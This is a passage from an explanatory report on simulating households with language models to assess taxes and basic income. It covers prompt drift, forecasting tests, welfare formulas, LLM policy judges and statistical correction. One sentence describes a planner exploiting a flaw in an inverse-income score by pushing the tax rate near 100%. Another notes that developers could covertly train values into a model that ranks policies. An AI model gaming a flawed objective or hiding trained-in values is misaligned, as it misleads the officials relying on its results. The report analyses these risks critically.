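If the prompt calls the payment government assistance, the model may simulate more renters with insecure jobs, because people often write about recipients of assistance as short of work. Calling it a tax rebate suggests a taxpayer with a regular wage. The amount is the same in both prompts, and the simulated effect is right for each type of person. But the first wording makes the estimated fall in hours worked more than four times too large, and the second turns it into a rise. These numbers are invented, and the size of the drift in a real simulation would depend on the model and the prompt.

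A tax rate can also reveal information about a household, because someone who faces a 45% rate is presumably well paid. EconAgent and TaxAgent give the model each household's expected wage and savings, which should limit this problem, but the model still has to infer debts, health and family commitments. Households trained by reinforcement learning largely avoid the problem because their skill and wealth are stored as numbers that introducing a new tax doesn't change.

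Wording can affect a simulation's results even when it carries no obvious information about a person. In *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, Nakajima (2026) had sixteen GPT-4.1 personas play repeated games in which two players choose whether to cooperate. Their average cooperation fell within a broad target range in three of four conditions, but the estimated effect of making the game much more likely to continue was about 8 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from −17 to 33. In a version without personas, rewording and moving one part of the instructions raised cooperation from 0 to 37 of 40 choices.

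### Fixing the prompt

The obvious remedy is to specify more details in the prompt. If both versions of the renter's prompt specify a steady job of 38 hours a week, the payment can no longer change the renter's job or hours. To fill in missing details, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated people in both groups about one, pick one of the answers at random, and add it to the persona in both groups. They then test for drift again and repeat the process until the drift is small enough.

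The choice of persona details affects drift. In the opinion survey, adding region, income, education and marital status made drift worse at first in several models, while questions about the experiment's topic reduced it. For a cash transfer, these questions might cover rent arrears, existing benefits and control over shifts. Lin and colleagues found that the estimated effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled, but they point out that a stable estimate can still be biased, because no persona covers everything.

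Longer personas can also make predictions less accurate. When Gui and Toubia told simulated shoppers the price of a competing drink, the shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost the same or less, and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't notice the other price, or prefer one brand. In a separate test, predictions improved at first and then got worse as the researchers expanded the personas from 14 personal details to 30. Similarly, a simulated renter may put every dollar towards arrears simply because the prompt mentions them.

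Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model that it is looking at an experiment in which the survey draws the price at random without the customer knowing. A high price is then not evidence about the shop. Their revised prompt reduced errors in every model they tried, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%. GPT-4o-mini's average error in the probability of a purchase fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which is still very large on a scale from 0 to 1. Training the model on people's answers about other kinds of product cut the error to 0.13, and explaining the experiment during both training and testing lowered it to 0.11.

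The comparison is flawed because the revised prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers. Some of the improvement may come from this change.

The method is also harder to apply to a national policy, because no one assigns such a policy at random. If a prompt describes a basic income as an experiment, the model should predict how people behave in an experiment, where payments are temporary and few neighbours receive them. Gui (2023) accepted in the abstract of an earlier version that the method estimates an effect specific to the experiment described, and recommended it for exploring the direction of effects.

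### Predicting the results of experiments

Despite these problems, language models have predicted many experimental results well. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative American samples, covering 476 effects and 105,165 participants. The study used GPT-4 to simulate how people would respond in each condition, then compared the average responses between conditions to predict each effect. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as good as human forecasters' predictions.

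A correlation can show that a model puts effects in the right order, but not that it gets their size right. If three policies have real effects of 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect. Gui and Toubia note that GPT-4's raw predictions were consistently too large. Such overestimates might not matter to a charity choosing which of ten appeals to test first, but they matter a great deal when setting a tax. A model that doubled every response would turn an elasticity of 0.25 into 0.5 and, in the earlier example of Saez's formula, lower the best top rate from about 62% to 44%.

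Later results have been mixed. Gui and Toubia cite a 2025 study of 11 behavioural-economics experiments in which simulations predicted individuals' answers accurately but reproduced only about half of the effects. According to Nakajima, the version of Hewitt and colleagues' work that *Nature* published in 2026 also found that the predicted effects were too large, and that predictions were less accurate for a collection of very large experiments.

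Most of these experiments show people some text and ask for an opinion. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) instead uses two field experiments that paid some participants for getting a COVID-19 vaccine and used official records to track who got one. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised first-dose vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants the researchers kept for testing. Four open models, after training on related experiments and surveys, estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o's estimate of 4.2 was close, but the trial's results were already public, so its training data may have included them.

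The researchers also trained the models on a pilot made up of a fifth of the trial's own participants. The models' vaccination rates then became realistic on every measure a survey could check, and in Sweden the models predicted individual decisions better than the group average did. But they estimated the payment's effect at only 1.6 to 2.8 points, close to the pilot's 1.6 points, because they had also learned the pilot's chance result. In Ghana, where the researchers assigned whole villages to each treatment, the pilot's estimate of one cash payment's effect even had the wrong sign.

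Batistoni and colleagues explain how a model can predict individuals well but miss a policy's effect. An effect of 5 percentage points changes their measure of individual accuracy by only about 0.002, so learning the effect barely improves a model's score. The trials were too small to establish that the models trained on the pilot were worse than other forecasts. But forecasting no effect, or using the pilot's own results as the forecast, did about as well, so the simulated participants added nothing that the researchers could detect.

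The closest test for cash transfers themselves uses the OpenResearch trial. Chernozhukov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 predict each participant's work, income and spending with $1,000 a month and with $50. They then measured how much the predictions improved the precision of an estimate corrected with real participants' data, a method covered in a later section. The predictions can improve precision even if the predicted effects are wrong. Opus 4.6 also finished training after the trial's results came out, so it may have seen them.

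### Forecasting results that were not yet public

The best evidence in favour of language models avoids that problem. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, almost all of which were randomised trials. The models forecast the effects without internet access, and Vivalt compared the forecasts with results first released after each model's training data ended. The full sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The sample for the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, has 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026.

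Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations of the outcome, so that effects on test scores and earnings are comparable. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.030 for GPT-5.1, an older model, on the same questions. Predicting the average effect in the other papers would have given a mean squared error of 0.035, and always predicting no effect would have given 0.040. Three recent models also mostly avoided the exaggeration seen in earlier studies. The slope relating their forecasts to the results was between 0.86 and 0.90, where 1 would be perfect.

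The models' uncertainty estimates also indicated which effects were harder to predict. Vivalt asked each model for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, they contained it 75% to 83% of the time. Errors were larger where the ranges were wider, so a government could use the width of the ranges to decide which policies most need a trial.

These results are impressive, but even an error that is small in standard deviations can be large compared with the effect of a transfer. Chernozhukov and colleagues' figures imply that weekly hours in the OpenResearch trial had a standard deviation of about 20. GPT-6 Astra's median error would then be about 1.1 hours a week, and its average error of 0.098 standard deviations would be about 2 hours. The transfer actually reduced weekly hours by 1.8, so a forecast with an average-sized error could predict either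 a slight rise or a fall of almost 4 hours. Part of the measured error is noise in the published results, so the models are somewhat more accurate than this.

The sample may also make the models look more accurate than they are. An automated process drew 14,103 questions from the plans, and most had no result that matched closely enough to use. Vivalt suggests that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast. The overall averages cover many kinds of intervention, so they don't show how accurate the models are on taxes and transfers. Unwelcome effects were also fairly rare among the results, and a fall in work is usually the effect a government fears from a basic income.

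Vivalt's tests gave the models a description of the whole study and asked them to forecast its result as an outside expert would, rather than play the participants. Gui and Toubia's revised prompt works in much the same way. When a researcher can describe a trial in detail, the evidence better supports asking a good model for the effect than simulating the recipients one by one. Asking for the effect also keeps the model from imagining different people in each group, because the same prompt describes both groups.

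A researcher who needs a simulated economy with changing wages and prices could still use direct forecasts to check how its households behave. If the households work 10% less after a payment but the direct forecast is a 3% reduction, the researcher should find out why before adding employers and taxes. Neither number would establish how a permanent national basic income affects work, and nobody could test a forecast of that effect until a country had introduced the policy.

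## Whose values decide which policy wins?

Even with a perfect forecast of how a basic income affects work, deciding whether a government should introduce one requires a judgement about how much the poorest household's gain counts against the richest household's loss. The builder of a simulation makes that judgement by choosing a social welfare function.

### Five scores for one tax

In the earlier example of three households, the 20% tax pays for an equal rebate, and the top earner responds by earning 10% less. The households' incomes change from 20,000, 40,000 and 120,000 to 27,200, 43,200 and 97,600. The two poorer households gain, the richest loses, and total income falls by 12,000.

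The table scores both outcomes in five ways. The last column shows the flat tax rate with the highest score if only the top earner responds, with an elasticity of 0.5.

| Score | No tax | 20% tax | Best flat rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 180,000 | 168,000 | 0% |
| Sum of logarithms of income | 32.20 | 32.37 | About 26% |
| Inverse-income weighting | 3.00 | 3.34 | About 55%, or nearly 100% |
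| Equality times productivity | 80,000 | 97,600 | About 60% |
| Income of the poorest household | 20,000 | 27,200 | About 67% |

Utilitarian scores add up everyone's wellbeing. If an extra pound is worth the same to everybody, the score is total income, and the tax loses. If wellbeing is instead measured as the logarithm of income, each 1% rise in income counts equally, so an extra pound is worth six times as much to someone with 20,000 as to someone with 120,000, and the tax wins. A full utilitarian score would also subtract the effort of working, which would help the tax a little because the top earner works less under it.

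A worst-off-first score depends only on the poorest household. The tax rate that scores best is the one that raises the most money from the top earner. Economists often call this score Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, though Rawls put equal basic liberties ahead of helping the worst off.

The inverse-income score adds up each household's income after tax divided by its earnings before tax. It peaks at a tax rate of about 55%, falls, and then rises above that peak as the rate approaches 100%, because the top earner has almost stopped earning and the formula divides a sizeable rebate by earnings close to zero. A planner that chose a rate near 100% to maximize this score would be exploiting the flaw noted earlier in *LLM Economist*'s score.

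Equality times productivity gives no weight to the richest household's income, although it sounds like a compromise between the poor and the rich. With three households, it equals twice the poorest household's income plus the middle household's income. With more households, the weights fall in equal steps from 2 for the poorest to 0 for the richest. If the richest household lost income and nobody else gained it, the score would stay the same as long as that household remained the richest.

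*The AI Economist* scored policies by equality times productivity in its main experiments and by an inverse-income weighting in others. *TaxAgent* used equality times average wealth, and *LLM Economist* used the inverse-income weighting. *TaxAI* and *Economic World Model* can maximize either gross domestic product or social welfare. None of these planners targeted only the income of the poorest household.

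*Economic World Model* also has a planner set retirement ages and pension contributions to grow the pension fund. The fund grows when people pay in more and retire later, so this goal leaves out the years of retirement they lose.

The choice of values can matter as much as the disputed elasticity. In Saez's formula, with *a* at 2 and an elasticity of 0.25, raising *G* from 0 to 0.5 lowers the best top rate from 67% to 50%. Doubling the elasticity in the earlier example lowered the rate by about as much.

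*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a theoretical study of automation, shows how the choice of benchmark can rule out a popular policy. In its model, firms automate too much because replacing workers also reduces the demand that other firms depend on. The benchmark is the level of automation that maximises firms' total profit, with no direct weight on workers' welfare. This was a deliberate choice to make the case for intervention as weak as possible, since any weight on workers would strengthen it. By this standard, only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem. Retraining workers and giving them shares help partly, while a basic income doesn't help because it leaves firms' reasons to automate unchanged. A basic income could still do well if policies were judged by how the poorest household fares, and *The AI Layoff Trap* acknowledges that a full welfare analysis would include more considerations.

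### What the scores leave out

If officials forced the poorest and richest households to trade incomes after the tax, the poorest would end up with 97,600 and the richest with 27,200. Four of the five scores would stay the same, because they depend only on the list of incomes and not on which household has which income. The fifth, the inverse-income score, would rise sharply. The household that lost 70,400 could object that it had a right to its property or that it had worked for the money, and everyone else could object that no law allowed the swap.

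Many people consider what people deserve when they judge a tax. The European Social Survey asks whether people by and large get what they deserve, and separately whether governments should reduce income differences. *Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025) uses both questions to compare ChatGPT's views with those of Europeans. A score based only on incomes doesn't account for answers to the first question.

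Income scores also don't measure how a payment reaches people. One scheme might pay a poor family 8,000 automatically, while another pays the same amount only after an official has inspected the family's home. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* makes dignity an aim of economic policy, and by that standard the two schemes would not be equally good.

The comparison also gives no weight to people outside the model. If the top household sends less money to relatives abroad after the tax, the table doesn't show the income those relatives lose. It leaves out the cost to future taxpayers if a government borrows to fund a transfer and the simulation ends before the debt is due.

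### Why an explicit formula still helps

A minister who calls a tax fair could mean almost anything, but a researcher who publishes a formula has committed to something that critics can read, change and run again. Economists have a standard formula for doing this:

score = sum over households of income^(1 − *ε*) / (1 − *ε*)

The number *ε* sets how much more a pound matters to a poorer household. When *ε* is 0, the score is total income. When it is 1, the formula breaks down and economists use logarithms instead. As it grows very large, the score comes to depend only on the poorest household's income. For the three households, the 20% tax and no tax score the same when *ε* is about 0.56, so the tax scores higher for anyone who thinks a pound is worth at least one and a half times as much to a person with half the income.

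If the top earner instead responds by earning 40% less, the policies tie at an *ε* of about 1.7, which means a pound is worth more than three times as much to a person with half the income. Two people who disagree about the tax can use these numbers to find out whether they disagree about values or about how the top earner will react, which is hard to do in an ordinary political argument. They can do this without using the simulation to decide which policy is better.

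Researchers could also estimate *ε* by surveying the public. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) suggests that left and right might disagree less about *ε* than one might expect from their arguments over taxes. But that survey concerned inequality in life satisfaction, and people may feel differently about inequality in income.

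Designers can treat rights as limits on policy instead of as part of the score, just as the hospital-policy programs described earlier had to respect limits on safety and access. For example, they could forbid a tax planner from imposing retroactive taxes. Letting people vote on the outcome, as Democratic AI did, avoids the need for a formula, but two of the three households could vote to take everything from the third. No formula can account for information that the simulation never recorded, such as how officials treat claimants.

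### When language models judge the policies

In the simulations so far, people chose how to score the policies, and artificial households lived under them. Language models can also judge the policies. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* (2026) assessed 24 labour, welfare and tax policies for a world in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) displaces workers. The scenarios ranged from a mild shock to a theoretical economy without human labour. The paper recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

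A negative income tax pays households below some income and taxes those above it. The 20% tax with an equal rebate is effectively a negative income tax. If nobody changes their earnings, each household receives 12,000 minus a fifth of its earnings, so those below 60,000 gain and those above it pay. DeepMind's paper therefore favours the kind of policy that loses on total income and wins on the other four scores.

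The abstract attributes the assessment to an "automated, multi-agent evaluation methodology", which suggests that the agents judged policies rather than simulated people living under them. But it doesn't specify what the agents did, what evidence they received, how the researchers combined the agents' scores or whether people checked the results. Without these details, others can't weigh the recommendation as a finding, so it remains a proposal to examine.

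The method of combining scores could by itself decide which policy wins. In the invented example below, judges score three policies out of 100 in two scenarios. Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score in the same scenario.

| Policy | Mild disruption | Severe disruption | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 90 | 10 | 50 | 80 |
| Public fund that owns AI shares | 40 | 90 | 65 | 50 |
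| Negative income tax | 60 | 60 | 60 | 30 |

The public fund has the highest average mark, but the negative income tax has the smallest possible regret. If mild disruption has an 80% chance, retraining has the highest expected mark, at 74. Any of the three policies can therefore come first without any change in the judges' marks. DeepMind's paper may use "least regret" more loosely than this calculation does, but any recommendation that covers such different futures needs a rule for weighing one against another.

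Jacobs and Imas (2026), two economists at Google DeepMind, discuss eleven policies in an essay of the same title. They assess the policies by agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, feasibility, and durability across scenarios. Including agency and democratic empowerment goes well beyond the income scores above, but somebody must still decide how much agency to give up for how much welfare. The essay was published by the DeepMind Institute, a platform started by researchers from Google and Google DeepMind. The Institute describes its pieces as conversation starters, not as Google's official view. Google also has a financial stake in how governments tax AI, which is another reason to want to see the full method.

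Human economists have worked on the same problem. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines the fiscal side and was written for a June 2026 conference on America's fiscal future. Participants commented on the paper, so other people have had a chance to question its reasoning, which is harder to do with a panel of agents that nobody has described. If human economists also favour a negative income tax, their agreement with language models would prove little, because economists have written favourably about the idea since at least the 1960s and language models learn from that writing.

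### Why agreement between copies is weak confirmation

Twenty agents that all favour a negative income tax look like a strong panel. But if all of them run on the same model, or on models with similar training, they tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians can express this as the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average:

equivalent judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

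Here *n* is the number of agents and *r* is the correlation between their errors. Twenty agents with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges, and a thousand would be equivalent to no more than 1.25. If the correlation were 0.2, twenty agents would be equivalent to about 4. Human panels have this problem too, because many economists studied the same textbooks, but their members at least have different careers, incomes and politics.

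Repeated runs are still useful for averaging out the random variation in a model's answers. Using several agents can also help, since one may catch another's arithmetic mistake or raise an objection the other missed. Giving the agents different roles, such as a trade unionist and a finance minister, may bring out more objections. But the researcher picks the roles, and each character's views still come from the same model's idea of what such a person would think.

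Values create a further difficulty because there may be no correct answer to measure a model's errors against. Buchanan and Foster (2026) argue in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that, in delegation generally, a model can reason well and still have no stable preference when goals conflict. They asked twelve models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. All twelve were risk averse, but the degree varied with the company that made them, so the same options led to materially different portfolios.

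That study was about risk, not redistribution, but risk matters when judging policies across uncertain futures. In the invented table, a strongly risk-averse judge would choose the negative income tax, which always scores 60, over the public fund, which has a higher average but could score 40. A panel of copies of that judge would be unanimous because they would all share the same default caution.

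The models in Buchanan and Foster's tests ranked investments consistently and avoided options that were plainly worse. But moving an option to a different position could change how much a model valued it, and so could adding a third option that nobody should want. This mostly affected close calls, which are probably common in an assessment of 24 policies.

### Which way do language models lean?

Most of the evidence about how models share money comes from the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum with another player who has no say. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families gave away more than people did. But in a common-fund game, DeepSeek contributed more than people and Qwen contributed less. The study found considerable differences between models in every game.

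Giving money away in a dictator game doesn't show that a language model supports redistribution. The model has no use for the $100, so it loses nothing by giving it away. Judging tax policy also involves dividing other people's money, much of which those people earned, while the dictator divides money it was given.

*Fair Like Us?* (2026) comes closer to the judge's task by asking models whether a given division of items is fair. Suppose three people share some goods, and one of them thinks their own bundle is worth 35% of the total and a neighbour's is worth 45%. The division is proportional for that person because they value their share at more than a third of the total, but it isn't envy-free because they value the neighbour's bundle more. Both people and models called envy-free divisions fair most often, followed by proportional ones. But most models, especially those with advanced reasoning,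 called envy-free divisions fair more often than people did, and every other kind less often.

That standard would be extremely strict if applied to incomes. Everyone would rather have a larger income, so if money were all that mattered, only equal incomes would be free of envy. A model that applied the standard to taxes would rate almost every real tax system as unfair. The experiment doesn't show whether models would do this, because nobody in it had earned the items.

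Opinion surveys include more direct questions about redistribution. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) puts survey questions to simulated versions of real people. One question is whether the government should improve living standards, and another is whether the person would pay more tax for better health care. A person can easily say yes to the first and no to the second, so the view on redistribution that a researcher attributes to a model depends on which question the researcher chose.

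*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports a persistent mismatch between models' opinions and the public's. It also reports that models often favour an answer because of its place in the list, and that their answers to political questions can become statistically random after researchers correct for this. So a finding that a model leans left or right on taxes needs to hold when the options are reshuffled before anyone uses it to explain a policy recommendation.

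Prompts can shift a model's leaning too. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models split sums of $5 to $15 with another player, either in a neutral state or after researchers had induced sadness. Sadness made models that reason before answering give more, as it does with people, while other models reacted less consistently. A report on poverty that opens with a sad story might have a similar effect on a model that then ranks policies. In *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues question how robust earlier findings from personas are and recommend testing models with many neutral versions of a prompt.

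Some researchers set their simulated agents' leanings on purpose. *General Social Agents* (2025) used people's choices in six dictator games to tune agents on three motives: efficiency, self-interest and dislike of inequality. This puts a value judgement into the instructions, where readers can see it.

Training can give a model values that don't appear in its prompt. Buchanan and Foster adjusted an open model to have chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. They also cite Lu, Chen and Hansen, who trained models towards explicit moral preferences in economic games. A developer could presumably set a model's dislike of inequality in the same way, and a government that asked the model to rank taxes would see no sign of this in the prompt. The government could reduce the risk by asking the model only to predict each household's outcome, then ranking the taxes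 itself with a published formula. The predictions might still be biased, but the government would know whose values determined the ranking.

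## When can simulated results count as evidence?

A government that ranks taxes with its own published formula still has to decide how far to trust a model's predicted outcomes. How much proof it needs depends on how it plans to use the simulation.

| Use | What would confirm the result | Cost of a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding loopholes and errors in a policy's rules | Working through the case under the actual rules | A wasted afternoon, or a loophole that stays hidden |
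| Generating hypotheses | A later study with people | Researchers test poor ideas and miss good ones |
| Planning a human study | A small pilot with people | The study is too small or asks the wrong questions |
| Estimating a real effect | Outcomes of people living under the policy | A government adopts a harmful policy or rejects a good one |

### Loopholes

In The AI Economist, simulated workers cut their tax by bunching income into one year. Anyone can confirm with a few lines of arithmetic that this works, so it doesn't matter that the workers were neural networks in a video game. Mistakes in benefit rules can be checked the same way. Suppose that for each extra pound a family earns, it pays 20 pence in income tax and loses 55 pence of one benefit and 30 pence of another, leaving it 5 pence poorer. A simulated family that kept refusing extra work would draw attention to the problem, which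 an official could then verify from the rules.

Trained agents can find real loopholes only if the program contains the real rules, so microsimulation models would suit this search better than the simpler economies described so far. A search that finds no loopholes doesn't prove there are none, because real taxpayers have accountants and more time. Confirming a loophole also doesn't show how many people would use it.

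### Simulated people as a pilot

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton and colleagues recommend running an experiment on simulated people before running it on real ones. A simulated pilot takes minutes and costs very little, so researchers can try many versions of a question, see whether the wording seems to matter, and practise their analysis on roughly realistic data.

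In one example, Horton and colleagues used a 1986 survey question about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm, which about 82% of people had called unfair or very unfair. They asked GPT-4 the question 100 times for each combination of four price rises and six political leanings. GPT-4 generally rated larger rises as less fair, and it objected more when given a left-leaning persona. The researchers then translated the question into ten languages, changed the shop and the product, and had GPT-4 write versions intended to produce different answers. Someone planning a survey on fair taxes could do all of this in a day. The results would be a poor guide to how much people disagree, though, because in about half of the combinations all 100 answers were the same.

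Horton and colleagues compare simulation work to economic theory. Economists use toy models to find possible explanations and don't expect them to describe the economy accurately. A simulation used this way needs less proof than one used to measure an effect. It can also be useful without being very accurate, because trained social scientists are often bad at predicting experimental results. The researchers still want people to confirm whatever the simulation suggests. All three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, which hosts their simulation code, and Horton advises Anthropic.

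The main risk in generating hypotheses this way is that too many of them will pass the simulation. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Cui and colleagues on 156 experiments in psychology and management. Language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas for improving a benefit, and 10 of them are good. At those rates, about 8 of the good ideas and 75 of the bad ones would pass. About 10% of the ideas that passed would be good, which is no better than choosing at random.

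This is close to a worst case, because the two rates are the highest that Cui and colleagues found and some of the human studies were probably too small to detect real effects. Ranking ideas by simulated effect size might also work better than a simple yes or no. But Hullman and colleagues point out that only comparisons with human results can show how informative such a ranking is. They would like laboratories to report how they used simulations alongside what they later found with people.

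Exaggerated effects can also make trials too small, because researchers use the expected effect to decide how many people to recruit. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a trial needs about 390 people in each group. If a simulation wrongly predicts an effect of 0.4, researchers would calculate that they need only about 98 in each group. A trial of that size would have about a 29% chance of detecting the real effect, and a government might wrongly conclude that the policy did nothing.

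Some uses of simulation in planning a study don't depend on realistic predictions. In the blog post *Validating language models as study participants* (2025), Hullman suggests using a language model to challenge a study's design. For a cash trial, the model could generate one dataset in which every recipient works an hour less a week, and another in which one recipient in twenty gives up a 20-hour-a-week job. Average weekly hours fall by one in both. If the planned analysis can't tell the two apart, the researchers can change it before the trial starts.

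### How researchers have checked their simulations

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 studies in which language-model agents interact. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the researchers, paid online workers or another language model found the agents believable. Most of the 35 ran their simulation only once. None included the sensitivity analysis needed to show which settings drove the results, partly because these simulations are expensive to run.

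Even the studies that used real data often checked the wrong thing. Researchers studying how a social-media algorithm affects its users tested whether the simulated posts read like real ones, although the algorithm's effect depends more on when and how users react to each other. Researchers would make the same mistake in a tax simulation if they checked whether a simulated newspaper deliverer talks like a real one, when the result depends on how many hours he works after a tax rise.

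According to Larooij and Törnberg, agent-based models have earned trust either by matching data closely or by being simple enough for a reader to follow, like Schelling's model of segregation. They doubt that language-model agents suit either approach, since such agents are hard to fit to data and nobody can fully explain their answers. The second doubt is too sweeping, because the AI Economist's workers were also opaque neural networks, yet their economy was simple enough for Zheng and colleagues to trace how a tax on the best builder lowered the price of wood and stone. Practice has also improved since Larooij and Törnberg's literature search ended in March 2025. For example, Onami and colleagues and Regmi and colleagues repeated their runs and tried more than one model.

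### Why resemblance is not enough

Better checks of this kind still don't justify replacing people with simulations. Hullman and colleagues examine the common argument that if simulated people matched real ones in one study, they can stand in for them in a related one. This is safe only if the model wasn't trained on the situations in question and its errors are unrelated to whatever the researcher is comparing, such as people who receive a payment and people who don't.

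The second condition is harder to meet because even small errors can badly distort an analysis. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which a language model's labels were 90% accurate. An analysis that treated the labels as real data was off by about 30%, and its 95% uncertainty ranges contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To rule out this problem, a researcher needs human answers from the same setting, and a researcher with enough of those doesn't need simulated ones. In Li and Ji's climate experiments, covered earlier, the simulated answers were also realistic but the effects were inaccurate.

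*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) makes a more optimistic case based on sample size. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, it calculates that going from 100 human answers to 1,000 simulated ones raises the chance of detecting the effect from about 52% to more than 99.9%. That would be right if the extra answers came from people, but simulated answers only make the estimate more precise for the simulated population, which may respond differently.

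In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) used data from experiments run by the website Upworthy and found that a language model's raw answers recovered only 39% of the effect on people. A million more simulated answers would have made the estimate very precise but would not have corrected this error.

### Correcting a simulation with real people

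Researchers can get a statistical guarantee by combining the simulation with a human sample. They simulate a large population and also simulate each person in the human sample. The real answers show how far off the simulation is on average, and the researchers add that gap to the simulated result:

corrected average = average simulated outcome + average of (human − simulated) in the human sample

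Suppose a pilot pays a new benefit to 500 people picked at random from the 100,000 who qualify. The simulation predicts that, with the benefit, all 100,000 would work an average of 31 hours a week and the 500 would average 30.5. The 500 actually average 28 hours, which is 2.5 fewer than predicted. Subtracting 2.5 from 31 gives a corrected estimate of 28.5 hours for all 100,000.

If the simulation had added ten hours for everybody, its average would be 41 and the gap −12.5, so the answer would still be 28.5. The simulation's general level therefore doesn't affect the answer. The simulation contributes only the information that the 500 people in the pilot seem likely to work slightly less than the rest of the population.

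A poor simulation gets even that difference wrong, so researchers give it a weight, *w*:

corrected average = human average + *w* × (simulated average for everyone − simulated average for the human sample)

With a weight of 1, this is the same as the first formula, and with a weight of 0, it ignores the simulation. The best weight depends mainly on *r*, the correlation between simulated and real answers. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that with the best weight and a very large simulated sample, *n* people give as precise an estimate as this many people would without a simulation:

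equivalent sample = *n* / (1 − *r*²)

For 500 people, this is about 521 if *r* is 0.2, 667 if it is 0.5, and 2,632 if it is 0.9. So at a correlation of 0.2, no number of simulated people is worth more than about 21 real ones. The weight matters as well. If simulated and real answers are equally spread out, the first formula makes 500 people worth only about 310 at a correlation of 0.2, which is worse than having no simulation.

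To estimate a policy's effect, researchers correct the simulated estimates separately for the group with the policy and the group without it, then take the difference. The gain in precision depends on how well the simulation predicts differences between people within each group. A model that gets the effect of cash completely wrong can still make a trial more precise if it predicts who works long hours. Chernozhukov and colleagues applied this method to the OpenResearch trial.

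Adding model predictions to human data has brought modest gains so far. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) treats people as the gold standard and a model's predictions as possibly useful additions. According to Hullman and colleagues, the study added 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, and the result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions alone, a gain of about 13%. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.35 between the predicted and human decisions. Another team gained up to 14% on two social surveys. Better models should raise these figures, but only up to a point, because people often answer the same question differently on different days.

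A gain of 13% may not be worth the trouble in an online survey, but it could be in a cash trial. The OpenResearch trial gave each of its 1,000 main recipients $36,000 over three years. A 13% gain there would be like adding 130 recipients, whose payments alone would have cost about $4.7 million. Researchers can often get some of this gain without a language model, by adjusting for how much participants worked before the trial, so a simulation should be judged by how much it adds to that adjustment.

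The guarantee holds only if the human sample represents the simulated population or the researchers know how to reweight it. A survey of website volunteers may not qualify. The researchers must use the same model and prompt for both groups, and the model must not have learned from these participants' answers. The human sample must also be large enough to estimate the gap reliably. Even then, the guarantee is about the average over many studies, so any single corrected estimate can still be wrong.

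The correction also can't extend the findings beyond the conditions the pilot tested. If donors fund a three-year trial in one city, the corrected result is a more precise estimate of the effects of a three-year, donor-funded payment in that city.

### Policies that nobody has lived under

The correction requires real outcomes from people living under the policy, which don't exist for a new national policy. The realistic simulation in the earlier OpenResearch trial example shows that a survey taken before the reform can't supply them.

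| | Without the large payment | With it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hours | 30.2 | 28.4 | −1.8 |
| Simulated hours | 29.0 | 29.6 | +0.6 |
| Simulated hours plus the gap from the group without it | 30.2 | 30.8 | +0.6 |

Adding the survey's 1.2-hour gap to both groups makes the result for the first group exactly right but doesn't change the estimated effect. Only data from people who had received the payment could reveal the error in the second group.

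The best way around this is to correct the simulation using evidence from older policies. Researchers learn from past experiments how simulated answers relate to real ones, then apply that relationship to a simulation of the new policy. Persson and colleagues work out when this correction is valid. In the Upworthy data, a flexible version of the method closed the gap left by the raw simulated answers.

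The correction depends on two main assumptions. First, the simulated answers, together with people's characteristics, must capture every way in which the policy changes real behaviour. If a payment leads people to work less partly because their partners are at home more, and the simulated answers don't account for partners, the correction will miss that part of the effect. Second, the relationship between simulated and real answers must be the same under the new policy as under the old ones. This is plausible for a payment of $600 a month when the earlier trials paid $500 and $1,000, but much less plausible for a permanent basic income that changes wages, taxes and what people think of as a normal working week.

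Researchers can test the first assumption on past experiments by checking whether the corrected predictions match the real average in each group. Failing the test counts against the method, but passing it only shows that the method worked for those policies. Persson and colleagues also give a limit on the error that arises when the new simulated cases differ from the ones used to learn the correction:

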